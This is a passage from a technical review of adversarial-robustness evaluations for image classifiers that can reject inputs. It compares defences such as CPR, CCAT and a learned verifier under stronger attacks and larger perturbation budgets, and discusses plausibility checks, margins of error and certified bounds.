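| ATRR | 91.2% → 0% | 44.8% → 11.5% | 48.8% → 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 96.1% → 90.4% | 55.8% → 14.7% | 56.7% → 17.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 95.8% → 86.7% | 62.0% → 18.7% | 57.1% → 21.9% |

On MNIST, only CPR and CCAT withstand any attacks at the larger budget. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, every defence loses most of its robustness, although CPR still has the highest scores.

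A confidence threshold is almost useless at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the adversarially trained network's score from 10.8% to 10.5%. The attacker can raise confidence in a wrong class above the threshold on nearly every image the network would get wrong. The threshold also still rejects some clean images, and each of those rejections counts as an error.

The ranking of the defences also changes with the budget. On MNIST, CCAT has the lowest score at 0.3, but at 0.4 it beats everything except CPR. On CIFAR-10, the two networks with a confidence threshold are tied at 8/255, but TRADES is 4.6 points ahead at 16/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found similar changes among ordinary classifiers and recommends plotting accuracy against the budget instead of reporting it at a single budget.

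### Why CPR holds up on MNIST

The shift rule explains most of the difference between the datasets. With an exact check, the classifier can accept a wrong answer only if the base model is wrong somewhere within a certain distance of the original input. That distance is the attack budget minus the consistency radius. On MNIST, it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which equals the budget used in training. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, it is 16 − 1.4 = 14.6 brightness levels, almost twice the 8 levels used in training.

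The rule also roughly predicts that CPR's score at the unseen budget will be at least the base model's accuracy at the shorter distance. Chen and colleagues measured that accuracy for MNIST. For the other datasets, the table gives an estimate interpolated linearly between the base model's accuracies at 8 and 16 levels.

| Dataset and base model | Base model at the shorter distance | CPR at the unseen budget |
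|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | about 17.5% | 14.7% |
| SVHN, TRADES | about 19.2% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | about 17.2% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | about 21.1% | 21.9% |

The predictions are close, given how crude the straight line is. They suggest that CPR extends the base model's protection by about one consistency radius and has no special ability to generalise to larger budgets. On MNIST, that radius happens to equal the gap between the two test budgets. At a budget of 0.45, the attacker would need to make the base model err within 0.35, a distance at which its training offers no protection. CPR's score would probably drop sharply somewhere above 0.4, but Chen and colleagues did not test larger budgets.

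The TRADES result on MNIST is 26 images out of 1,000 below the minimum possible with an exact check, assuming the base model's accuracy at 0.3 is 89.3%. Either CPR's approximate check failed on some of the attacked images, or the base model is less robust at 0.3 than the tests showed.

Using a larger radius to get the same protection on CIFAR-10 would be impractical. To reduce a perturbation of 16 levels to the 8 used in training, the radius would have to be 8 levels. An exact check at that radius would reduce accuracy on clean images to the base model's robust accuracy at 8 levels, which is at most 47.6% for the adversarially trained network.

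### Comparing losses across budgets

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% at both budgets. The 7.3% is a relative reduction and comes from the unseen budget under the ramp rejection loss with t = 2, where the best competing defence has a loss of 0.849 and CPR on a TRADES network has a loss of 0.787. The difference is 0.062, or 7.3% of 0.849.

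The same improvement looks much larger as a change in accuracy. When rejecting altered images carries no penalty, CPR raises the share of images that survive from 15.1% to 21.9%, an increase of nearly half. Both descriptions are correct, but a developer who saw only those would not know that attacks still succeed on almost four-fifths of the images.

The "at least" claim applies only to the five rejection losses in the main comparison. Under the linear ramp, which Chen and colleagues report in an appendix, the loss falls 5.8%, from 0.849 to 0.800.

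Comparing one defence's losses at the two budgets is harder because the inner attack's radius, αε, grows with the budget. On CIFAR-10 it doubles, so at α = 0.1 a rejection counts as an error for changes of up to 0.8 levels at the seen budget and 1.6 levels at the unseen one. The ramp also changes with the budget. With t = 2, rejecting an image altered by 4 levels gives a loss of 0.25 when the budget is 8 levels and 0.56 when it is 16, although the image and the consequences of rejecting it are the same.

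Halving α when the budget doubles keeps the inner radius fixed. For CPR on the TRADES network, the loss rises from 0.429 at α = 0.1 with the smaller budget to 0.781 at α = 0.05 with the larger one, and the whole increase comes from the outer attack.

On MNIST, rejections still matter at the unseen budget because the outer attacks succeed on few images. CPR on the adversarially trained network has a loss of 0.096 when only rejections of clean images count, 0.187 under the ramp with t = 2, and 0.340 under the linear ramp. Its strong result at 0.4 therefore depends heavily on how small the penalty is for rejecting a large change.

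### CCAT under a stronger attack

Stutz and colleagues designed CCAT to withstand attacks not used in training. They argue that the confident predictions of ordinary adversarial training are hard to extrapolate meaningfully, so a network can be confidently wrong on perturbations just outside the budget. They hoped that CCAT's low confidence at the edge of the budget would continue beyond it. On the straight line between an image of a 2 and an image of a 7, for example, CCAT's confidence drops quickly and stays low, while an adversarially trained network remains confident throughout.

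Their original results, below, are error rates among the images that the attacker can get accepted, so lower is better. Both networks reject inputs that they classify with low confidence.

| Dataset | Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 (seen) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 3 | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.03 (seen) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
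| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.03 (seen) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT seemed to generalise well to larger ℓ∞ budgets on MNIST and SVHN, though not on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues then trained their own CCAT networks and compared two attacks on them. PGD with backtracking, the main attack of Stutz and colleagues, keeps a step only if it improves the objective and otherwise tries a smaller one. HCMOA targets each wrong class separately and tries three step sizes. The table gives robust accuracy with detection.

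| Dataset | Backtracking, seen | Backtracking, unseen | HCMOA, seen | HCMOA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 38.2% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

Doubling the perturbation budget on SVHN appears to lower CCAT's score by only 1.8 points under backtracking, but lowers it by 36.2 points, to 9.1%, under HCMOA. The full set of outer attacks lowers the score further to 5.5%, less than half that of an adversarially trained network that cannot reject inputs.

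The comparison is a little unfair to the original tests, which used backtracking as one of seven attacks. Together, the seven attacks produced an error rate of 53.1% on SVHN, so roughly 47% of images survived, not 62.3%. On CIFAR-10, the combined results had already shown that CCAT fails at the larger budget. But the drop from about 47% to 9.1% on SVHN is still far too large for the original conclusion to hold.

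Backtracking probably gets stuck because CCAT's training makes confidence nearly flat over large areas. In the re-test, backtracking's steps start at a quarter of a brightness level, and each one has to improve the objective. HCMOA's largest steps are ten times as long and can cross a flat area or a dip. Chen and colleagues changed the step sizes and the handling of target classes together, so their results do not show which change mattered more.

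In the original tests, Stutz and colleagues ran 84 attacks on SVHN, counting each restart as a separate attack. On CCAT, the strongest attack produced an error rate of 23.6% and the next strongest only 13.7%, but all of them together produced 39.1%. On the adversarially trained network, the strongest attack alone reached 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%. They took the larger gap on CCAT to mean that it was harder to attack, but the gap also meant that most runs missed adversarial examples that others found, so more or better runs would probably have found more.

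### What a claim of generalisation needs

A weak attack can exaggerate robustness even more at an unseen budget than at the seen one. On SVHN, switching to HCMOA lowered CCAT's score by 18.8 points at the seen budget and by 53.2 at the unseen one. A larger budget allows more adversarial examples, but an attack that gets stuck near its starting point cannot reach them. Its success rate barely rises with the budget, so the defence appears to generalise.

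A score that falls very slowly as the budget grows should make a tester suspicious. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. In *DRIFT* (2025), accuracy under non-adaptive PGD falls slowly, from 76.1% at 2/255 to 68.3% at 8/255 and 58.6% at 20/255. The paper treats these figures only as an upper bound and tests adaptive attacks separately.

Low confidence on points between two ordinary images is also weak evidence that a classifier can resist an attacker, because it describes typical points outside the training budget and an attacker looks for exceptions. It is better evidence that the classifier can handle accidental damage. Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common defects, and its error rate was 8.5%, compared with 16.2% for their adversarially trained network. That result does not depend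 on the strength of an attack search, so the re-test does not affect it.

### New procedures in the same budget

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) uses "unseen" mainly for new search procedures. Its defence keeps an ordinary classifier fixed and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. Training uses seven steps of PGD to search for images that make the classifier return a chosen wrong class and push the verifier away from the true class. The verifier then learns to recover the true class. In use, the defence rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class that the classifier returns.

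The table shows the bypass rate, which is how often the verifier accepts an altered image that fools the classifier. The thresholds reject about 5% of clean images. STL-10 is a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (used in training) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
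| ℓ2 attack, budget 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Carlini and colleagues warn that adversarial training can overfit to its own attack, for example by making the gradients useless. The three ℓ∞ attacks all have a budget of 8/255 and take the verifier into account. On CIFAR-10 their bypass rates are within half a point of each other, so the verifier has not merely learned to stop the version of PGD used in training.

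But the new procedures are similar to PGD. APGD is a version of it, and the third attack ends with 80 steps of PGD against the classifier and verifier together, so misleading gradients could make all three attacks fail. As with CPR, it would be useful to add a gradient-free search on the same objective.

The verifier still performs much better than the simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the attacker bypassed a confidence threshold on the ordinary classifier 99.4% of the time. Almost all of the improvement comes from training on attacks. In one comparison, removing that training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The training attack is also designed to imitate the target class's typical activity inside the classifier, but leaving this out lowered the average bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%.

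A new attack procedure can matter much more when a detector relies on traces left by one attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a detector for models that answer questions about images, which counts how many of 256 internal features linked to attacks an image activates. On one dataset, a single-layer detector caught 95% of altered images when the researchers chose the features using the attack under test, M-Attack, but 35% when they used an older attack. Combining three layers raised the 35% to 99%. None of these attacks tried to avoid the detector, so the 99% shows only that it recognises the usual traces of an attack that wasn't used to choose its features.

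### New distance measures

The ℓ2 attack bypasses the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe as limited robustness across types of perturbation. The size of the budget is a simpler explanation. On a 32 by 32 colour image, shifting every pixel value by 13.8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 3.0, so the ℓ2 budget includes every ℓ∞ change of up to 13.8 levels, well beyond the 8 used in training. An attacker could bypass the verifier more often just by making larger ℓ∞ changes than those used in training.

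STL-10 images have nine times as many pixel values, so the same ℓ2 budget allows a smaller shift if the attacker changes every value equally, only 4.6 levels at full resolution. This probably explains why the ℓ2 attack is weaker than the ℓ∞ attacks on STL-10 but much stronger on the other two datasets. To separate the effects of distance and size, a tester could run the ℓ2 attack at several budgets, including ones too small to contain the whole ℓ∞ budget.

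The same calculation exposes a problem in the original CCAT results. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 2 includes every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.036, so an attacker with that budget can use any adversarial image found under the ℓ∞ training budget of 0.03. Yet the error rate on CIFAR-10 is 68.4% under ℓ∞ and only 52.2% under ℓ2. Stutz and colleagues divide by the number of images the attacker can get accepted, which could lower the rate by a few points, but not by 16. The ℓ2 attacks must have failed on many images where the ℓ∞ attacks succeeded. The SVHN results have the same problem, with error rates of 39.1% under ℓ∞ and 29.0% under ℓ2.

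The MNIST results are a better test of a new distance measure, because neither budget contains the other. An ℓ2 budget of 3 lets the attacker turn nine black pixels fully white, which the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 forbids. But it does not let the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which would give an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. The adversarially trained network's error rate rises from 1.7% under ℓ∞ to 81.5% under ℓ2, so its protection is specific to the distance used in training. CCAT's rate under ℓ2 is only 0.3%, but Chen and colleagues repeated only the ℓ∞ tests, so this figure needs testing with stronger ℓ2 attacks before anyone relies on it.

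Training on attacks under one distance does not guarantee robustness to larger budgets under that distance either. Stutz and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, where the ℓ2 attacks had a budget of 0.5. Its error rate was 88.5% when the ℓ2 budget was raised to 2.

### When a budget is too large

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between breaking a defence and showing that it has limited use. If its designers claim robustness only to perturbations of up to 0.3, an attack at 0.4 does not refute them, though developers may still learn from it. The 0% scores on MNIST therefore do not refute the robustness claimed for adversarial training. CCAT is different because its designers claimed that it would withstand larger perturbations.

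A budget can also be so large that the task no longer makes sense. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform grey square. A classifier that must answer can only guess the digit, but a selective classifier can reject the square. This rejection is not an error at α = 0, so even a budget of 0.5 can be a reasonable test of whether the classifier rejects the inputs it should. At α = 1 the rejection counts as an error, and the test becomes impossible to pass.

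Tramèr and colleagues could edit most MNIST digits within a budget of 0.4 so that people read them as different digits. Rejection without penalty is therefore easier to justify at 0.4 than at 0.3.

For colour photographs, the largest perturbation budget that preserves the content varies from image to image. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that changes within a very large budget, such as 32/255, can alter what a picture shows. High-contrast pictures keep their content at larger budgets than low-contrast ones. A budget of 16/255 may therefore be fair for a sharp photograph of a ship but not for one taken in fog.

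Asking people to label the images could settle how many of the failures at 16/255 are unfair. Tramèr and colleagues did this for digits, with 40 people each labelling 100 images, half of them unaltered. A similar study of the CIFAR-10 images that defeat CPR at 16/255 would show how often people still see the original object.

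## How far to trust the measured robustness

The attacks used to measure these robust accuracies may have missed adversarial examples, so every figure is an upper bound. Comparing what a defence achieves by rejecting inputs with what ordinary classifiers achieve when they reject none can reveal an implausible figure without further attacks.

### From rejecting to classifying at half the budget

Tramèr proves that one can turn any detector (here, any classifier that can reject inputs) into a slow classifier that always answers. If the detector's robust accuracy with detection is 57% at a budget ε, the slow classifier's robust accuracy is at least 57% at ε/2. Given an input z, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

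1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, return its answer.
2. If the detector rejects z, search for any input within ε/2 of z that it accepts, and return the answer for that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

This works for any clean input x on which the detector is robust, meaning that it accepts x, classifies it correctly, and gives the right class to every input within ε of x that it accepts. Suppose an attacker moves x to z, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, it classifies z correctly. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 will find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of z. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector classifies that input correctly too.

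The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image when the change is measured by the size of the patch, because that measure does not obey the inequality.

The converse also holds. By the shift rule, adding an exact consistency check with radius ε/2 to a classifier that is robust at ε/2 makes a detector that is robust at ε. This conversion reduces clean accuracy, whereas the slow classifier is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector it came from.

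If computing time is ignored, free rejection only doubles the budget that a defence can withstand. The gain is smaller if rejections within αε count as errors. In that case, a similar argument with a search radius of (1 − α)ε/2 gives a slow classifier robust at (1 + α)ε/2.

### The link to error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction to the standard result that a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". Turning one valid message into the other takes three flipped bits, so the receiver can detect any one or two errors. If at most one bit can flip, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, which for 011 is 111.

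A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and an altered image corresponds to a corrupted one. The detector only flags that something is wrong, while the slow classifier searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts.

### A plausibility test

The proof is useful for comparing the classifier that a detector implies with those researchers have built. If the implied classifier is far more robust than any of them, either the detector's designers have made an unreported breakthrough in classification or their attacks were too weak. The proof cannot break a defence, because it does not produce an adversarial example. Nobody can run the slow classifier reliably either, because searching a deep network for an accepted input is intractable.

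Tramèr says it is an open question whether a slow classifier can be more robust than a fast one, but gives reasons to doubt that it can. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computation. The slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector, and it uses its extra computation only when classifying inputs.

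Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Many of their designers had reported only error rates, so he added up the shares of clean inputs misclassified, clean inputs rejected and attacks missed, then subtracted the total from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the claimed robust accuracy, since some inputs may be counted twice. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the estimate is 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%.

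The table shows that claim and seven others about detectors by Miller, Lee, Li, Roth, Jha, Yu and their colleagues, and by Hendrycks and Gimpel. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Detector | Images | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
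| Lee | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Jha | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Yu | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The gap was sometimes small, as for Yu, but often 20 points or more. The main reason is that most designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

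Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Roth's detector passed, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. CCAT's score of 43.7% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with backtracking would also have passed, but HCMOA then lowered it to 27.7%.

### Applying the test to CPR

CPR's best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 57.1%, which implies a slow classifier with 57.1% at 4/255. This is plausible, because the best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached about 79% there. The implied figure is also below a stricter benchmark, the estimated accuracy of CPR's own base model at 4/255. That model classifies 82.1% of clean images correctly and 48.7% under attack at 8/255, and linear interpolation between the two gives about 65% at 4/255.

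CPR's score is still 57.1% at α = 0.2, which implies the same accuracy at 4.8 brightness levels. The straight-line estimate for the base model at that distance is about 62%. On MNIST, CPR's score of 90.4% at distance 0.4 implies the same accuracy at 0.2. A TRADES classifier had already reached 94% at 0.25, so this claim passes the check too.

The standard of comparison has risen since 2022. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey scores 75.28% at 8/255. The leaderboard has no list for CIFAR-10 at 4/255, but the same model must score between 75.28% and its clean accuracy of 93.6% at that size, and linear interpolation suggests about 84%. A claimed robust accuracy would now look suspicious only if it were well over 80% for a detector tested at 8/255, or above 75.28% for one tested at 16/255.

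The worst of the old claims still look implausible by the higher standard. Lee's 81% implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and Li's implies one with 80% at 13/255. No model in the survey reaches 76% even at the smaller perturbation of 8/255. Robustness is lower still on harder images. Bunzel reports averages of 32.12% for 38 models on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 46.69% for 30 models on ImageNet at 4/255.

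### A defence that retrains on the test images

In 2023, Palumbo and colleagues cited the same test as evidence that their evaluation of TLDR was reliable, because TLDR's score of 73.9% was below the 79% mark. The ICML version reports 81.6% for a larger network, above the mark. By then, they described the equivalence as a result for classifiers that stay fixed during testing.

The proof depends on having a fixed detector, because the slow classifier queries the same detector about many nearby inputs. TLDR instead trains a new network for each batch, and that network's measured accuracy covers only the images in the batch. Retraining for every candidate input would repair the proof if the batch held a single image and the random seed were fixed, because TLDR would then always give the same answer for the same image.

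Another problem with larger batches is that the 81.6% is an average over the batch, and different alterations may cause different images to fail. A search through many altered batches could therefore find wrong answers for far more than 18.4% of the images. TLDR also learns from the unlabelled test images, so it should be compared with other classifiers that retrain on them. The 81.6% does not suggest that the attack failed, and by the same reasoning the 73.9% was not good evidence that the attack was sound.

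### How much could be chance

Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 test images. For a measured share p of n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.571 and n = 1,000, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so the attacks would probably fail on between 54% and 60% of all such images. With 10,000 images, the margin would be about one point.

The difference between two defences has a wider margin of error than either figure alone, because both figures are uncertain. The table compares the better version of CPR with the best other defence on robust accuracy with detection.

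| Dataset and budget | CPR | Best other defence | Difference in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seen | 96.1% | 94.0% | 2.1 | ±1.9 |
| MNIST, unseen | 90.4% | 75.5% | 14.9 | ±3.2 |
| SVHN, seen | 62.0% | 52.9% | 9.1 | ±4.3 |
| SVHN, unseen | 18.7% | 12.6% | 6.1 | ±3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, seen | 57.1% | 50.0% | 7.1 | ±4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen | 21.9% | 15.2% | 6.7 | ±3.4 |

CPR's lead is larger than the margin in all six rows, though only barely on MNIST at the seen budget, where the other version of CPR leads by 1.8 points, which is within the margin. Other small differences are also within the margin. On CIFAR-10 at the seen budget, the results don't show which base model works better with CPR (57.1% against 56.7%). On SVHN, CPR with standard adversarial training is only 2.9 points ahead of TRADES with a confidence threshold.

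Chen and colleagues report a 7.3% reduction in total robust loss for CIFAR-10. By the same calculation, the underlying difference of 0.062 has a margin of error of about 0.034, so the reduction could be as small as about 3% or as large as about 11%.

These margins are probably too wide. Both defences were tested on the same 1,000 images, and hard images tend to defeat both, but the margins are calculated as if the images were different. If only CPR withstood the attack on 121 images and only the other defence did on 50, the difference would still be 7.1 points, but the margin would shrink to about 2.5. Publishing the result for each image would let readers calculate the actual margin.

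Sampling error matters less when a tester adds an attack to an ensemble. If CHCMOA fails on seven images and another attack succeeds on them, the classifier is certainly not robust on those seven. The only uncertainty is how much the added attack would lower measured robustness on other images.

None of this covers variation in training. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once with fixed random seeds, and a network trained from other starting weights would score somewhat differently. The difference may be small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports spreads of at most 0.25 points for AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100. If those spreads are across training runs, variation of that size would cast doubt only on the MNIST result. However, those networks cannot reject inputs, and a rejection rule could add more variation.

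Small test sets can also hide the effect of a weaker attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 2,500 of the 10,000 test images and a reduced AutoAttack, and its figures were about half a point above the leaderboard's. At a robust accuracy of 70%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

### What a certificate adds

For each image that a certified defence counts as robust, there is a proof that no permitted change to the image can make the defence accept a wrong answer. The share of such images is a lower bound on the true robustness, and attacks give an upper bound.

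It is impossible to test every altered version of an image. If values can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which allows about 10^3,780 versions of one image. Certified defences therefore use methods such as interval bound propagation, which are fast but often fail to prove robustness even where it exists.

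Tramèr lists the certified results below for CIFAR-10. The detector is that of Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector and the classifier match almost exactly, as the factor of two predicts. This match is weaker evidence than it would be for defences tested with attacks, because a slow method could certify far more robustness. With unlimited time, one could certify any truly robust network by checking every altered image.

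Certified accuracy is far lower than accuracy measured under attack. At 8/255, the certified classifier guarantees 33%, while the best model in Bunzel's survey keeps 75.28% under attack. Among defences that can reject inputs, the certified detector guarantees 37%, while CPR keeps 57.1% under attack. Baharlouei and colleagues raised the certified figure by more than 5% by using several rejection classes, but most of that gap remains.

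These figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the accuracy of any single one. The certified detector's true robust accuracy lies between 37% and its clean accuracy of about 44%. That range is narrow, but the detector gets more than half of clean images wrong. CPR correctly classifies about 78% of clean images but has no certificate.

However, the base model's true robust accuracy is an informal lower bound on CPR's true score. CPR can accept a wrong answer only where the base model is wrong, and it does not reject a clean image if the base model gives the same answer throughout the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, the base model's robust accuracy is 48.7%. This figure is an upper bound on the true accuracy, but AutoAttack is far more reliable on an ordinary classifier than on one that rejects. If the figure is right,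 better attacks could lower CPR's score of 57.1% by at most 8.4 percentage points.

### Signs of a failed attack

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* sums up the advice of Carlini and colleagues as using adaptive attacks, using diverse attacks and verifying that they have converged. A tester can check the last of these, and look for other faults, with a few extra runs:

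| Extra run | Working attack | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Double the iterations | Robust accuracy barely changes | It keeps falling |
| Add random starts | Few new images break | Each start breaks different images |
| Plot the objective at each step | It rises, then levels off | It stays flat from the start or swings up and down |
| Raise the budget in stages | Robust accuracy falls to zero | It levels off above zero |
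| Search without gradients | It breaks nothing new | It breaks images that the gradient attack missed |

For a selective classifier, the tester should also run the defence on the images with the highest objective values. If the defence rejects many of them, the search may be working well on the wrong objective. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the budget test can stop at an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which allows any image.

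*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks. One uses the first-order stationary condition, which estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. For a gradient g and a current change d, it is

ε · (sum of the absolute values of g) − d · g.

For example, suppose an attack can change each of two pixel values by up to 8 levels, the gradient is (0.02, −0.01) and the current change is (8, −3). Multiplying the budget by the sum of the absolute gradient values, then subtracting the dot product of the gradient and the change, gives 8 × 0.03 − 0.19 = 0.05. The first value is already at its limit, and lowering the second by another 5 levels would add 0.05 to the loss. A result near zero normally means that the search has converged, but a defence that makes all the gradients vanish also gives zero.

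*Auto-ART* also compares white-box with black-box results, using a threshold of 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points, the threshold is too lenient, because the gap that revealed the problem with thermometer encoding was only 13 points.

More computation doesn't guarantee a better attack. When Chen and colleagues re-tested CCAT, they ran the backtracking attack for 1,000 iterations from ten random starts, but HCMOA did far better with 200 iterations from six.

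Their tests of CPR include several of these safeguards but do not show how its score changes with more iterations or restarts.

### Has anyone else tested CPR?

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of CPR, although its code is public. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed to break CPR, but that is weak evidence of its robustness. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, a 2026 benchmark of selective classification, compares training methods, rejects inputs by an uncertainty score and uses AutoAttack as its main test, so it would be of little use for judging CPR's consistency check.

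Palumbo and colleagues, four of whom also worked on CPR, came closest to a re-test. They trained networks at 4/255, added a PGD consistency check and attacked the result at 8/255 with their own rejection-aware loss. Robust accuracy was 56.4% for a small CIFAR-10 network and 60.1% for a larger one. Without the check, the same kinds of network scored 56.4% and 60.2% at 4/255, so the check doubled the perturbation size they could withstand at almost the same accuracy, as the theory allows.

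The agreement is less impressive if the check's radius was half the budget, as the theory prescribes. An exact check of that size would reject enough clean images to lower the score to the base model's accuracy at 4/255, however weak the attack was.

A re-test would be most informative on MNIST at the unseen budget of 0.4. The base model's robust accuracy there is zero, so the informal floor is also zero, and all of CPR's 90.4% depends on the PGD check and on attacks that have to approximate the check's gradient.
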